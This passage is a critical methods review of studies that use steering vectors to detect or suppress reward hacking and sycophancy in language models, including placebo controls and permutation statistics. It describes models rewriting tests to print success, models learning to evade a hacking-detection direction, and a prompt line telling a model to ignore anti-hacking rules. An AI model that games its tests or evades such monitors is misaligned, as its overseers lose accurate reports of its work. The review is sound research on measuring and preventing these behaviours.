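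### What made the hacks easy to sort

According to wassname, the classifier had an easier task than intended. All the hacks added in the first 30 steps came from another source, while the model wrote all the honest solutions itself. A direction could therefore separate hacks from honest solutions by any difference between the sources, such as phrasing or layout. Text from elsewhere probably differs from the model's own along many meaningful directions, including one about vampires, and a random direction would pick up some of the difference too.

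This is plausible, but the table alone doesn't establish it. A direct test would add honest solutions from the same outside source, 4 per batch like the hacks, and check whether the vampire vector still works. wassname recommends balancing the batches this way but gives no suppression results for it.

The number of flagged answers could also matter, because the more updates a rule sends to the second adapter, the more of the model's learning the developers delete, including hacks. If the reward-hacking and placebo vectors flagged more answers than the random one, they would suppress more hacking even if they were no better at telling hacks from honest answers. Flagging answers at random, at the same rate as each vector, would measure this effect. Reporting how many problems each model still solved would help too, because indiscriminate deletion should also reduce the ability to solve problems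 honestly.

### Is 0.094 different from zero?

Only the gap between the random direction and the two meaningful ones suggests that meaning mattered, and that gap may come from very few answers. Each evaluation used 32 problems, so 0.094 could be 3 hacks. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 3 of 32 against 0 of 32 about 24% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.24), so this is no evidence of a difference.

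The rate without routing, 0.323, is probably an average over three evaluations, because no whole number of answers out of 32 gives that rate but 31 out of 96 does. If the other rows are averages of the same kind, the comparison is 9 of 96 against 0 of 96, and p is about 0.003.

However, wassname doesn't state how many training runs each row represents. If the three evaluations are checkpoints from one run, the answers aren't independent and the p-value is too small. If they are three separate runs per direction, the fairest comparison is between runs. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so even if every run in one group scored higher than every run in the other, the two-sided p-value would be 0.10.

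The random direction also lay outside the subspace that the adapters work in, while the two meaningful vectors lay inside it. It may have sorted answers badly for that reason, rather than because it had no meaning. A random direction drawn from inside the subspace would be a matched control, and it might also have reached 0.000.

### The vector as a classifier

For the corrected test, wassname trained the model without outside hacks, saved the first checkpoint that both solved problems and hacked, and recorded its answers. The question was then how well each direction picked out the hacks. The measure was an F-score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) with recall R (the share of hacks that are flagged):

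F = 1.25 P R / (0.25 P + R)

This version gives precision more weight. A classifier with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 scores 0.67, while one with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8 scores 0.44.

The pairs were either handwritten or generated by the model itself. A direction fitted to the true labels shows roughly what a single direction can achieve when labels are available.

| Where the direction was measured | Self-generated pairs | Handwritten pairs | Fitted to labels | Vampires minus werewolves |
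|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Weight gradients | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Adapter input subspace | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Adapter output | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

No direction obtained without labels scored above 0.45. In the residual stream, the fitted direction reached 0.69, so the activations contained usable information about hacking that the contrast pairs did not capture. The placebo no longer matched the best hacking vector at any site, as expected if the outside hacks had caused the earlier tie. It still beat the handwritten pairs on weight gradients, where it also scored highest. This resembles Nadaf's result for harmless chat.

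The differences between columns are hard to judge without knowing how many hacks were in the sample. At the adapter's output, the direction fitted to true labels did worse than the self-generated one (0.30 against 0.45). Fitting to labels should help, so a reversal this large suggests that the fit did not carry over to new answers or that the scores are noisy. wassname also tried many kinds of contrast pair, including philosophical ones, and kept the coding pairs because they did best, but did no such search for the placebo.

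F-scores also depend on how common hacks are. The model card *vGROUT first-hack bootstrap (Qwen3-4B, seed 43)* describes a checkpoint from the same project at which 6.6% of training answers were hacks. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of other answers. It would score 0.41 at a hack rate of 6.6% and 0.87 at 50%. A low score may therefore reflect the rarity of hacks as much as a poor direction. The low score is still the relevant one for routing, because at a 6.6% hack rate most of the answers this classifier flags would be honest.

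The same model card proposes starting every condition from one frozen checkpoint, which removes one source of noise from the comparison between the real and placebo vectors. But every result then depends on a single warm-up run, with seed 43, and a different vector might do better from another checkpoint. Routing also can't affect what the model learned during the warm-up, because that is already in its weights.

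### Splitting the adapters from the start

A vector that can't sort answers reliably might still make one adapter learn hacks faster than the other. To test this, wassname initialised the two adapters from task data and the direction between cheating and clean solutions, using opposite signs for the two. The hope was that the adapter already pointing towards cheating would learn hacking most easily, so that absorption would collect it there without any flagging.

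With both adapters active, the trained model hacked 52.9% of the time. Resetting the hack-oriented adapter lowered this to 19.5%, a 63% reduction, and the model still solved 17.2% of problems. Methods that use labelled hacks suppress hacking almost completely.

The control reversed the signs, so the adapter to be deleted started out oriented towards clean solutions. After deletion, this model hacked 22% of the time and solved 15% of problems. The difference between 19.5% and 22% is less than one answer in 32, so the result gives little support to wassname's tentative reading that the sign matters. If the direction steered hacks into one adapter, deleting the other should have left most of the hacking in place.

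A simpler explanation would be that deleting either adapter undoes much of what the model learned. The remaining controls can't test this, because they set the starting values in other ways but deployed the full adapter. Training a pair of adapters from ordinary random starting values and then deleting one would show how much hacking deletion removes when no direction is used. The controls also ran for 40 steps and the two signed versions for 30, so the signed versions had less time to learn the loophole.

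### Penalising a shortcut direction

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) studied a similar loophole and used a direction to change the reward itself. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on LeetCode problems. The models could rewrite the test function but were not prompted to do so. An answer earned 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing every test.

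Both models went through the same three phases with each of five random seeds. At first they rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new checks. After about 10 steps they mostly tried to solve the problems. After about 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, which now just printed a success message. They seem to have gone back because honest solutions rarely earned reward. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, and when the researchers limited how many correct answers counted in each update, the rewriting resumed sooner.

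The "shortcut" direction is a difference of means over 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to code. In one pair, one speaker plans to close support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the other plans to fix the problem. Wu and Tang also extracted directions for verbosity, formality and code style as placebos for detection. The shortcut direction separated hacks from other answers with an AUC of 0.97, while the three placebos reached 0.51 to 0.57, close to chance.

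This result isn't directly comparable with the scores for Qwen3-4B, which look much worse, because the measures differ. The task was probably also easier here, because the hacks late in training were frequent and nearly uniform, whereas the task in the Qwen3-4B experiment was to find the first few hacks a model produced.

For each answer, Wu and Tang compute a score z, the number of standard deviations by which its component along the shortcut direction exceeds the group's average. They describe taking the activation at the prompt's last token, but that activation is identical for all answers to the same prompt, so z would always be zero. The scores presumably come from the answers. If z is positive, the reward r becomes either

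r′ = r − α z

or

r′ = r (1 − α σ(z))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) lies between 0.5 and 1 for positive z. An answer that scores below average keeps its full reward.

The strength α matters more than the formulas suggest. The table gives the modified reward for a successful hack, which originally earned 3.5.

| Score z | Subtracted, α = 2 | Multiplied, α = 1 | Multiplied, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
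| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −1.6 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −2.7 |

An honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests receives a reward of 0.5. With multiplication at α = 1, most hacks still receive more than that. At α = 2, every hack with an above-average score receives a negative reward. This fits the hack rates measured in Phi-4-mini, which were 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2. With subtraction, a hack with a score of 1 still receives three times as much as an honest failure, which helps explain why subtraction worked less well.

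The next table compares the methods at α = 2. The hack rate was measured when the model could rewrite the tests, and the solve rate when it could not.

| Training method | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction projected out while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
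| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Shortcut penalty, subtracted | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Shortcut penalty, multiplied | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Training without the loophole gave solve rates of 15.2% and 6.8%, so the multiplied penalty recovered much of the lost ability. The penalty also reduced hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B.

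The judge is a useful comparison because it penalises hacks without using any direction and comes fairly close. Wu and Tang attribute its weaker result to the judge acting only at inference time, but their judge also changes the reward during training. The weaker result could just as well be due to a difference in the size of the penalty.

The placebo directions were used only in the detection test, and no training run penalised verbosity, formality or a random direction. Such a penalty would apply to both hacks and honest answers, so it should be much less effective. But it would also reduce the reward for hacking, which alone might delay the model's return to the loophole. Penalising the placebo directions at the same strength would measure how much of the fall from 99.9% to 24.9% comes from recognising hacks.

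A penalty relative to the group also creates an incentive to evade the shortcut direction. If every answer in a group is a hack, those with below-average scores keep 3.5 points while the others lose most or all of theirs, so training reinforces hacks that score lower on the direction. Wu and Tang made the penalty one-sided to avoid rewarding low scores, but comparing each answer with the group's average rewards them anyway. Rescoring the hacks that remain after training would show whether the model had learned to evade the direction.

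### Capping a hacking direction while the model works

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) intervened on Qwen3.5-27B while it worked on long programming tasks, without changing its weights. The tests are contradictory, so a model can pass them only by cheating, for example by having a function return different results for the same input. An attempt can run to 120 turns and take about three hours.

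The researchers built their reward-hacking direction from two sets of sentences in the model's own reasoning, one in which it commits to a hack and one in which it explicitly declines to. For each set, they subtracted the average activation of the other sentences in the same attempt, which gave two directions with a cosine of 0.35. They suspected that the shared part reflects being about to act, since both kinds of sentence usually come just before the model does something. To cancel that part, they used the difference between the two directions, scaled to length one.

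In addition to ordinary steering, Meek and colleagues used capping, which changes an activation only if its component along the direction v exceeds a threshold τ:

h′ = h − max(0, h·v − τ) v

In the earlier toy model, capping the component at the benign average of 1.5 turns (3, 0, 3), whose component is 4, into (1.33, −0.83, 1.33). The cap leaves (0, 3, 0) unchanged because its component is only 1. Steering and ablation would have changed both vectors.

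They also trained vectors to make sentences that reject hacking more likely, and extracted another vector from reasoning that cites a list of rules against hacking. The table shows results for one setting of each method, with two attempts at each of 30 tasks. The last column shows the solve rate on the original versions of the tasks, whose tests are sound.

| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved original task |
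|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Hacking direction, capped at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Hacking direction, steered at −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Trained vector, steered at 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Rule-citing vector, steered at 8 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Rules added to the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

The drop in hacking is too large to be sampling noise. The differences in the last column could be noise, and the trained vector's 82% is not evidence of improved ability.

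The controls are the unsteered model, the prompt and the original tasks. The original tasks rule out that steering made the model too incompetent to hack. But Meek and colleagues tested no random or placebo direction, and all 20 of their steering settings produced less hacking than no steering. Either every direction was well chosen, or hacking in such long attempts is easy to disrupt. A hack usually requires the model to detect the contradiction, devise a trick and carry it out, and disrupting any of these steps might be enough to make it stop and submit what it has.

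Meek and colleagues built a separate direction for being close to ending a stretch of reasoning, and its cosine with the hacking direction was −0.24. Steering away from hacking therefore also pushes the model somewhat towards finishing, which could explain part of the rise in honest submissions from 60% to 88%. Steering along the finishing direction alone would be a good placebo test. For capping, a random direction would need a threshold that changes the activations by as much on average as the original cap does. Meek and colleagues already measured this average change for their own interventions.

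The best evidence that the direction has some specific meaning comes from a different task, in which the model wrote six short stories about a character who would lose something by answering a question truthfully. It wrote each story 20 times at each steering strength. The character lied in 33% of the unsteered stories, in 56% with steering at strength 16 towards hacking, and in 27% with steering at the same strength away from it. If any change of that size had the same effect, steering either way should have moved the rate in the same direction. But the fall from 33% to 27% is within sampling error, and in one story, about a job interview, steering away from hacking raised the rate of lying from 70% to 90%.

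Steering along the same direction lowered hacking from 42% to 28% on 309 everyday requests with a gradable loophole. The researchers used a strength of −24, tuned on 91 other requests from the same set, which was much stronger than the programming tasks needed.

A prompt did about as well as steering on the programming tasks, but Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are easier to undo. When they added one sentence to the user's message telling the model to disregard any rule that kept it from passing the tests, most of the prompt's benefit disappeared. They did not report how the steered model behaved with that sentence, so it is still an assumption that steering is harder to undo.

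A placebo for a reward-hacking vector needs a subject unconnected to the task, such as vampires and werewolves. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* extracted a vector from pairs that differed only in whether a machine or a human would grade the answer. Neither side of the pairs mentions cheating, but steering Qwen3.6-27B with the vector changed how much the model hacked. Used as a placebo, this vector would have made a real hacking vector look unremarkable, because expecting an automated grader is a reason to look for loopholes.

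## The SteerCheck audit with three kinds of random direction

The quality of a placebo direction depends on which unrelated subject the researcher chooses. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) instead drew 960 control directions by three fixed rules and compared them with a vector for reducing sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. They did no fine-tuning, so there were no training seeds to vary. The vector beat every control from two of the rules but not every control from the third.

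The sycophancy vector is an ordinary difference-of-means direction, and Luo and colleagues added it at layer 28 to every token after the prompt. They measured its effect on 128 questions using the gap between the logits of the truthful and sycophantic answers. A logit is the raw score a model converts into a token's probability. They fixed the tests and thresholds before seeing the results.

### Matching directions by their effect on predictions

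Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers amplify some directions and are barely affected by others. A random vector of matched length might therefore perform worse than the extracted one only because little of it reaches the output. Luo and colleagues instead matched directions by how much they changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts unrelated to sycophancy.

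They measured this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the unsteered model gives token i a probability of pᵢ and the steered model gives it qᵢ, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence is the average amount by which steering lowers the log-probability of the tokens that the unsteered model would write. It is zero only when the steered and unsteered models make identical predictions. If the unsteered model gives two tokens a 50% chance each, a KL divergence of 0.1 means that steering has raised one of them to about 71%.

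For each direction, the researchers searched for the coefficient that put κ, the average KL divergence over the first 16 tokens, between 0.09 and 0.11. They used only the neutral prompts in this search, so they couldn't pick a coefficient because it reduced sycophancy.

A short derivation shows what the matching holds fixed. Suppose steering changes the logit of token i by δᵢ. Its new probability is proportional to pᵢ exp(δᵢ), and substituting this into the definition gives

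KL(p‖q) = log E[exp(δ)] − E[δ]

where both averages use the unsteered probabilities. For small changes, the first term is approximately E[δ] + ½ Var(δ), so

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Var(δ)

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for vectors added just before the model computes its logits. Suppose there are two equally likely tokens. Raising both logits by 0.5 is a change with zero variance, and it leaves the probabilities the same. Raising one logit by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 is a change of the same length, but its variance is 0.25, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.125 (the exact value is 0.120).

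When the vector enters at an earlier layer, the change in the logits is roughly c J v, where J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. Its variance is then c² times a quadratic form in v, and averaging over the neutral text gives

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to a small step in each direction. *FishBack* (2026) carries it back from the output to the steered layer in the same way. Doubling the coefficient c roughly quadruples κ, so if c = 20 gives a κ of 0.4, c = 10 should give about 0.1.

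For small steps, the behaviour score s changes by about c (v·∇s). Solving the previous formula for c and substituting gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

With κ fixed, directions differ only in how much they change the behaviour per unit of general disturbance. Suppose two unit vectors have the same v·∇s, but vᵀFv is four times as large for the first. They have the same effect at equal length, but at equal KL divergence the second has twice the effect of the first.

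Other researchers have used KL divergence for similar purposes. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses a limit on KL divergence to set a vector's strength. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) divides the rise in a target answer's probability by the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts. When the task was to continue sequences such as the days of the week, this ratio in Gemma-2-2B was 1.31 at layer 24 and 0.000 at layer 13.

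The approximation is reliable only for small interventions, and Entesari and colleagues point out that it can be above or below the true value. These errors don't affect the matching, because Luo and colleagues measured κ directly. However, the match holds only for the neutral prompts, so two vectors that disturb ordinary text equally could still differ in how much they weaken refusals of harmful requests.

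### Three rules for drawing controls

The first family, called isotropic, consists of Haar-random directions. They are matched to the extracted vector only in KL divergence.

The second family comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which activations vary most. If the columns of U are the top eight of these, and a contains eight independent normal numbers, then

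v_PCA = U a / ‖U a‖

Each such control is drawn at random from the directions that the model's activations use most, without regard to which answers are sycophantic.

To draw the third family, Luo and colleagues went back to the contrast pairs. If dᵢ is the difference in activations within pair i, then

v_sign = (1/n) Σ εᵢ dᵢ

where a coin flip sets each εᵢ to +1 or −1. This reverses the labels in about half the pairs. It preserves the texts, the pairing, the size of each difference and the extraction method. It is meant to destroy only the consistent labelling of one side as truthful and the other as sycophantic. If that labelling were arbitrary, the extracted vector would be just one more pattern of signs.

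### The result, and why 100 draws were too few

The extracted vector raised the score by 4.23 on average. The table compares this with 320 directions from each family.

| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that did at least as well | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.0093 |
| Top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.0093 |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 | 0.0156 |

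The threshold was 0.01, so the vector passed the first two comparisons and failed the third. The adjusted p-values use Holm's correction for three tests, which multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, then raises any adjusted value that is below the previous one to match it. With no exceedances in 320 draws, the usual formula gives 1/321, which becomes 3/321 = 0.0093 after adjustment. With four exceedances, it gives 5/321 = 0.0156, which is unchanged because it is the largest p-value.

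An initial run used 100 directions per family. Even if no control had matched the extracted vector, the adjusted p-value would have been 3/101 = 0.0297, so the vector could not have passed. An adjusted value below 0.01 requires at least 300 directions per family.

The third comparison failed narrowly, with four exceedances in 320 draws when two would have been few enough to pass. Four in 320 is 1.25%, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the comparison could easily have passed with another set of 320 draws.

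The isotropic controls raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the extracted vector's effect, which shows how much a generic disturbance can do. The average would be about zero if reversing a direction simply reversed its effect, because a random direction and its negative are equally likely.

The extracted vector's effect depends much more on its sign. Adding the vector raised the score by 4.23, and adding its negative lowered it by 3.90. The average of these two changes, the part that doesn't depend on the sign, is only 0.17, so a generic disturbance is a poor explanation for the result.

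### Alignment leakage

After the main test, Luo and colleagues reconstructed all 960 controls and measured their cosines with the extracted vector.

| Control family | Standard deviation of cosine | Controls with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top eight principal components | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | 25.3% |

Isotropic directions are almost orthogonal to the extracted vector, as expected in 5,120 dimensions, but many sign-randomised directions are not. The four that beat the extracted vector pointed in a similar direction to it, with cosines of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93. Luo and colleagues call this retained similarity "alignment leakage".

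If the extracted vector lay entirely within the top eight PCA components, its cosines with the PCA controls would have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.354. The measured 0.338 implies that roughly 90% of the vector's squared length lies there. The PCA controls are therefore drawn from a space of only eight dimensions that contains most of the extracted vector.

It may seem that reversing half the labels should cancel whatever the pairs have in common. It does on average, but any single pattern of coin flips leaves an imbalance, and so does the noise. Let u be the extracted vector scaled to length one, and let pᵢ = dᵢ·u be the component of pair i along it. The sign-randomised vector's component along u is

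(1/n) Σ εᵢ pᵢ

which has mean zero and standard deviation rms(p)/√n, where rms is the root mean square. The cross terms in the vector's squared length also average to zero, so its typical length is rms(‖d‖)/√n. Dividing the first by the second cancels √n and gives the diagnostic

A = rms(p) / rms(‖d‖)

which approximates the standard deviation of the cosine. Adding more pairs doesn't reduce it.

The toy model from the start has two pairs, with differences (3, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 3). Its extracted direction is u = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), and two pairs allow only four sign patterns.

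| Signs | Resulting vector | Cosine with u |
|---|---|---|
| +, + | (2, 1, 2) | 1 |
| +, − | (1, −1, −1) | −0.19 |
| −, + | (−1, 1, 1) | 0.19 |
| −, − | (−2, −1, −2) | −1 |

The components along u are 8/3 and 10/3, with a root mean square of 3.02. The lengths are √10 and √14, with a root mean square of 3.46. So A is 0.87, while the true standard deviation of the four cosines is 0.72. The approximation is rough because the length of the resulting vector depends heavily on the signs when there are only two pairs.

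Suppose there are many pairs, and each difference has a component of 3 along u and a component of 4 at right angles to u, pointing a different way in each pair. Then A = 3/5 = 0.6, whether there are 100 pairs or 10,000. This is close to the sycophancy vector's A of 0.606. In the example, about 22% of sign-randomised directions would have a cosine above 0.5, close to the measured 25.3%.

Luo and colleagues also calculated A for 21 sets of activations from two related Qwen models, covering three sets of contrast pairs at seven layers each. The simulated standard deviation of the cosine was at least 0.44 in every case, and A predicted it well (correlation 0.979, average error 0.075). Calculating A requires only the stored activations, so other researchers could report it with almost no extra computation.

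### Why leakage doesn't void the p-value

The p-value of 0.0156 depends only on the assumption that, if the labels carried no information, either orientation of each pair would have been equally likely. Under this assumption, the extracted vector is one random sign pattern among many, and the p-value is valid however similar the patterns are.

Because of leakage, even an extracted vector that represents truthfulness must outperform close copies of itself, so failing the comparison isn't good evidence that the vector is non-specific. Passing would show that the consistent labelling mattered, but not what the vector represents. A vector for saying "No" could also pass, because the truthful answer in these contrast pairs always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes", and shuffling the labels disrupts the "Yes"/"No" pattern along with the truthful/sycophantic one.

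Luo and colleagues did not include a placebo direction, which would have avoided reusing the same differences.

Close copies are especially hard to outperform because of their effect sizes. The researchers grouped all 960 controls by cosine similarity and averaged the effects in each group.

| Average cosine with the extracted vector | Share of its effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
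| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A direction with a cosine of only 0.30 had nearly three quarters of the full effect, so a vector's effectiveness is poor evidence that it points in exactly the right direction. The groups mix families that differ in more than cosine, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of cosine. It also covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model.

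To find out how strong a direction had to be to pass, Luo and colleagues built some with a known cosine t with the gradient of the behaviour score:

v(t) = t g + √(1 − t²) n

Here g is the gradient scaled to unit length, and n is a unit vector orthogonal to it. With 100 controls per family and the 95th percentile as the threshold, directions with t = 0.20 beat all three families, but those with t = 0.15 did not. The extracted vector had a cosine of 0.154 with the gradient. So directions built to influence the behaviour about as directly as the extracted vector failed an easier version of the test, which makes the failure against the sign-randomised family even weaker evidence.

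### Positive controls

Failing the complete test would mean little if no vector could pass it, so Luo and colleagues also tested vectors meant to make a model continue English text in French, which should be easy, and vectors meant to make text less toxic. They used 512 items and 999 random directions per family. To pass, a vector had to beat all three families on both its average effect and a worst-case measure, the 26th-lowest effect among the 512 items.

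| Model | Vector | Average effect | Worst-case effect | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | French | 12.5 | 7.17 | yes |
| Qwen3-14B | Less toxic | 1.12 | −0.285 | no |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | French | 1.23 | 0.534 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Less toxic | 2.65 | 0.611 | yes |

These results show that a vector can pass, but the test was slightly different. The researchers reversed exactly eight pairs in each block of 16 instead of flipping a coin for every pair. Any component that all the pairs share then cancels exactly, so these controls probably leak less. In the toy model, balanced signs rule out the two patterns with cosines of 1 and −1 and leave only the two with ±0.19.

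Balanced signs also raise the problem that Hemerik and Goeman described for balanced permutations. The extracted vector has all positive signs, which a balanced draw can never produce, so it cannot be treated as just another member of the comparison set. The p-values may therefore be too small.

The three passes also all failed to hold up in a sensitivity check with Γ = 1.10, which in the usual convention allows one orientation of a pair to be favoured over the other at odds of up to 1.1 to 1.

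### When steering makes some answers worse

For the sycophancy vector, the worst-case measure was the seventh-lowest effect among 128 questions, which was −1.50. Steering therefore lowered the truthfulness score by at least 1.5 on seven questions, even though it raised the average by 4.23.

The vector failed this test against all three families, with adjusted p-values of 0.969, 0.872 and 0.794. Undoing Holm's correction implies that 310 of the 320 isotropic directions had a worst-case effect at least as good as the vector's, as did 139 of the PCA directions and 84 of the sign-randomised ones. One reason may be that a vector with large effects can cause larger failures than a random direction that has little effect.

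Luo and colleagues caution that they don't know this test's power, its chance of passing a vector that deserves to pass. They used the directions of known alignment to calibrate only the test of the average effect. The failure therefore doesn't show that the vector is no better than random on its worst questions. But the seven reversals are direct observations and don't depend on the test's power.

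Such reversals are common. Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested steering on 40 multiple-choice datasets in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat (*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, 2024). For each question, they measured how quickly the logit gap between the two answers grew with steering strength. On several datasets, steering shifted the gap the wrong way for almost half the questions.

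Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan, Chanin and colleagues extracted the vectors from contrast pairs whose target answers were balanced between A and B, and between Yes and No. Steering still worked better for one label than the other, and the better label differed between datasets. Balancing the pairs is therefore not enough to make a vector independent of the format. Luo and colleagues did not balance their pairs, and "No" was always on the truthful side.

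Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs that a vector will be reliable, using vectors extracted from 36 of these datasets in Llama 2-7B-Chat. When the differences within pairs pointed more consistently along the steering vector, steering had larger effects and moved fewer answers in the wrong direction. Clearer separation between the two sides of the pairs also predicted better steering.

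In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found the same pattern in six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on 38 datasets. The average cosine between the pairs and the vector correlated with steering success at 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.69 to 0.82, for a signal-to-noise ratio defined as the squared distance between the two sides' means divided by the total variance within the sides.

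Billa's predictor, which needs no contrast pairs, applies the model's output matrix to intermediate activations and checks whether the correct answer already ranks first. Across 24 simple concepts in five models, the best accuracy at any layer had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strength of steering.

Bas and Novak found a near-zero correlation between separation and steering success in free-form answers, while the studies that found strong correlations measured single-token probabilities. These predictors may therefore not carry over to the open-ended questions that researchers use to measure emergent misalignment. They also predict how well steering works for a whole dataset or concept, not which individual answers will get worse.

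Braun's consistency measure is closely related to A. When pairs agree well, steering tends to be more reliable, but sign-randomised controls are also closer to the extracted vector. The vectors most likely to work are therefore the hardest to distinguish from these controls.

### New questions and human raters

Luo and colleagues repeated the audit with 1,024 factual claims from FEVER, a public fact-checking dataset. In Qwen3-14B, steering raised the average logit gap in favour of the correct answer by 0.37 but did not measurably improve accuracy. The p-value against the sign-randomised family was 0.18. DeepSeek-V2-Lite showed no reliable improvement on either measure, and in Gemma-3-27B steering lowered the gap.

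The researchers also tested whether the vectors made the models more truthful or just more inclined to disagree. For each of 64 science facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They scored the answers by comparing complete answer choices and by comparing the likelihood of correct and incorrect continuations.

Steering raised both scores in Qwen and DeepSeek when the user was wrong. In three of these four cases, it also lowered the score when the user was right, by 0.13 to 0.29 points. Luo and colleagues consider this consistent with general opposition to the user, which would also fit contrast pairs whose truthful side always begins with "No". The exception was Qwen with complete answer choices, where the score rose whether the user was right or wrong, but accuracy with mistaken users fell slightly, from 79.7% to 78.1%.

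A study that tested the model only on mistaken users would have reported four successes. The equivalent check for a misalignment vector is whether the model still gives good answers to questions where it already behaved well.

Three people also rated free-form answers to these prompts. When the user was wrong, steering raised the share of factually correct answers by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek and by less than 2 in Qwen. It did not lower the share in either model when the user was right. Steering thus worked better in free text than in the scored tests for DeepSeek and worse for Qwen, so success on one measure does not establish success on the other.

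The researchers had planned to extend these ratings to the control directions with an automatic judge, Gemma-3-27B, which labelled 246,528 answers. Its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights every category equally, was 0.562 against the human ratings. This was below the required 0.80, so they treated its labels as descriptive only. The human raters agreed almost perfectly with each other, but their task was easy because most answers were correct and nearly all were coherent.

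### The six-step protocol

Luo and colleagues turned the lessons of the audit into a procedure for other researchers:

1. Choose the neutral prompts, the number of tokens and the target KL divergence in advance, so that every direction disturbs the model equally.
2. Find the coefficient for every direction, extracted or random, using only the neutral prompts. This prevents tuning on the behaviour under test.
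3. Measure each control's cosine with the extracted vector and plot the effects against it. If quite different directions work almost as well, the vector's success can't show that its exact direction matters.
4. If the controls reuse the same contrast pairs, report A and the distribution of cosines to show how much of the extracted vector they retain.
5. Test separately whether the score changes, whether the vector beats the controls, whether its negative has the opposite effect, and whether the model's actual choices improve. Report each model and layer on its own.
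6. Before concluding that a vector is not specific, test directions of known alignment and report the weakest one that the test can detect.

They require steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 for a positive claim about a vector, and steps 4 and 6 for a negative one.
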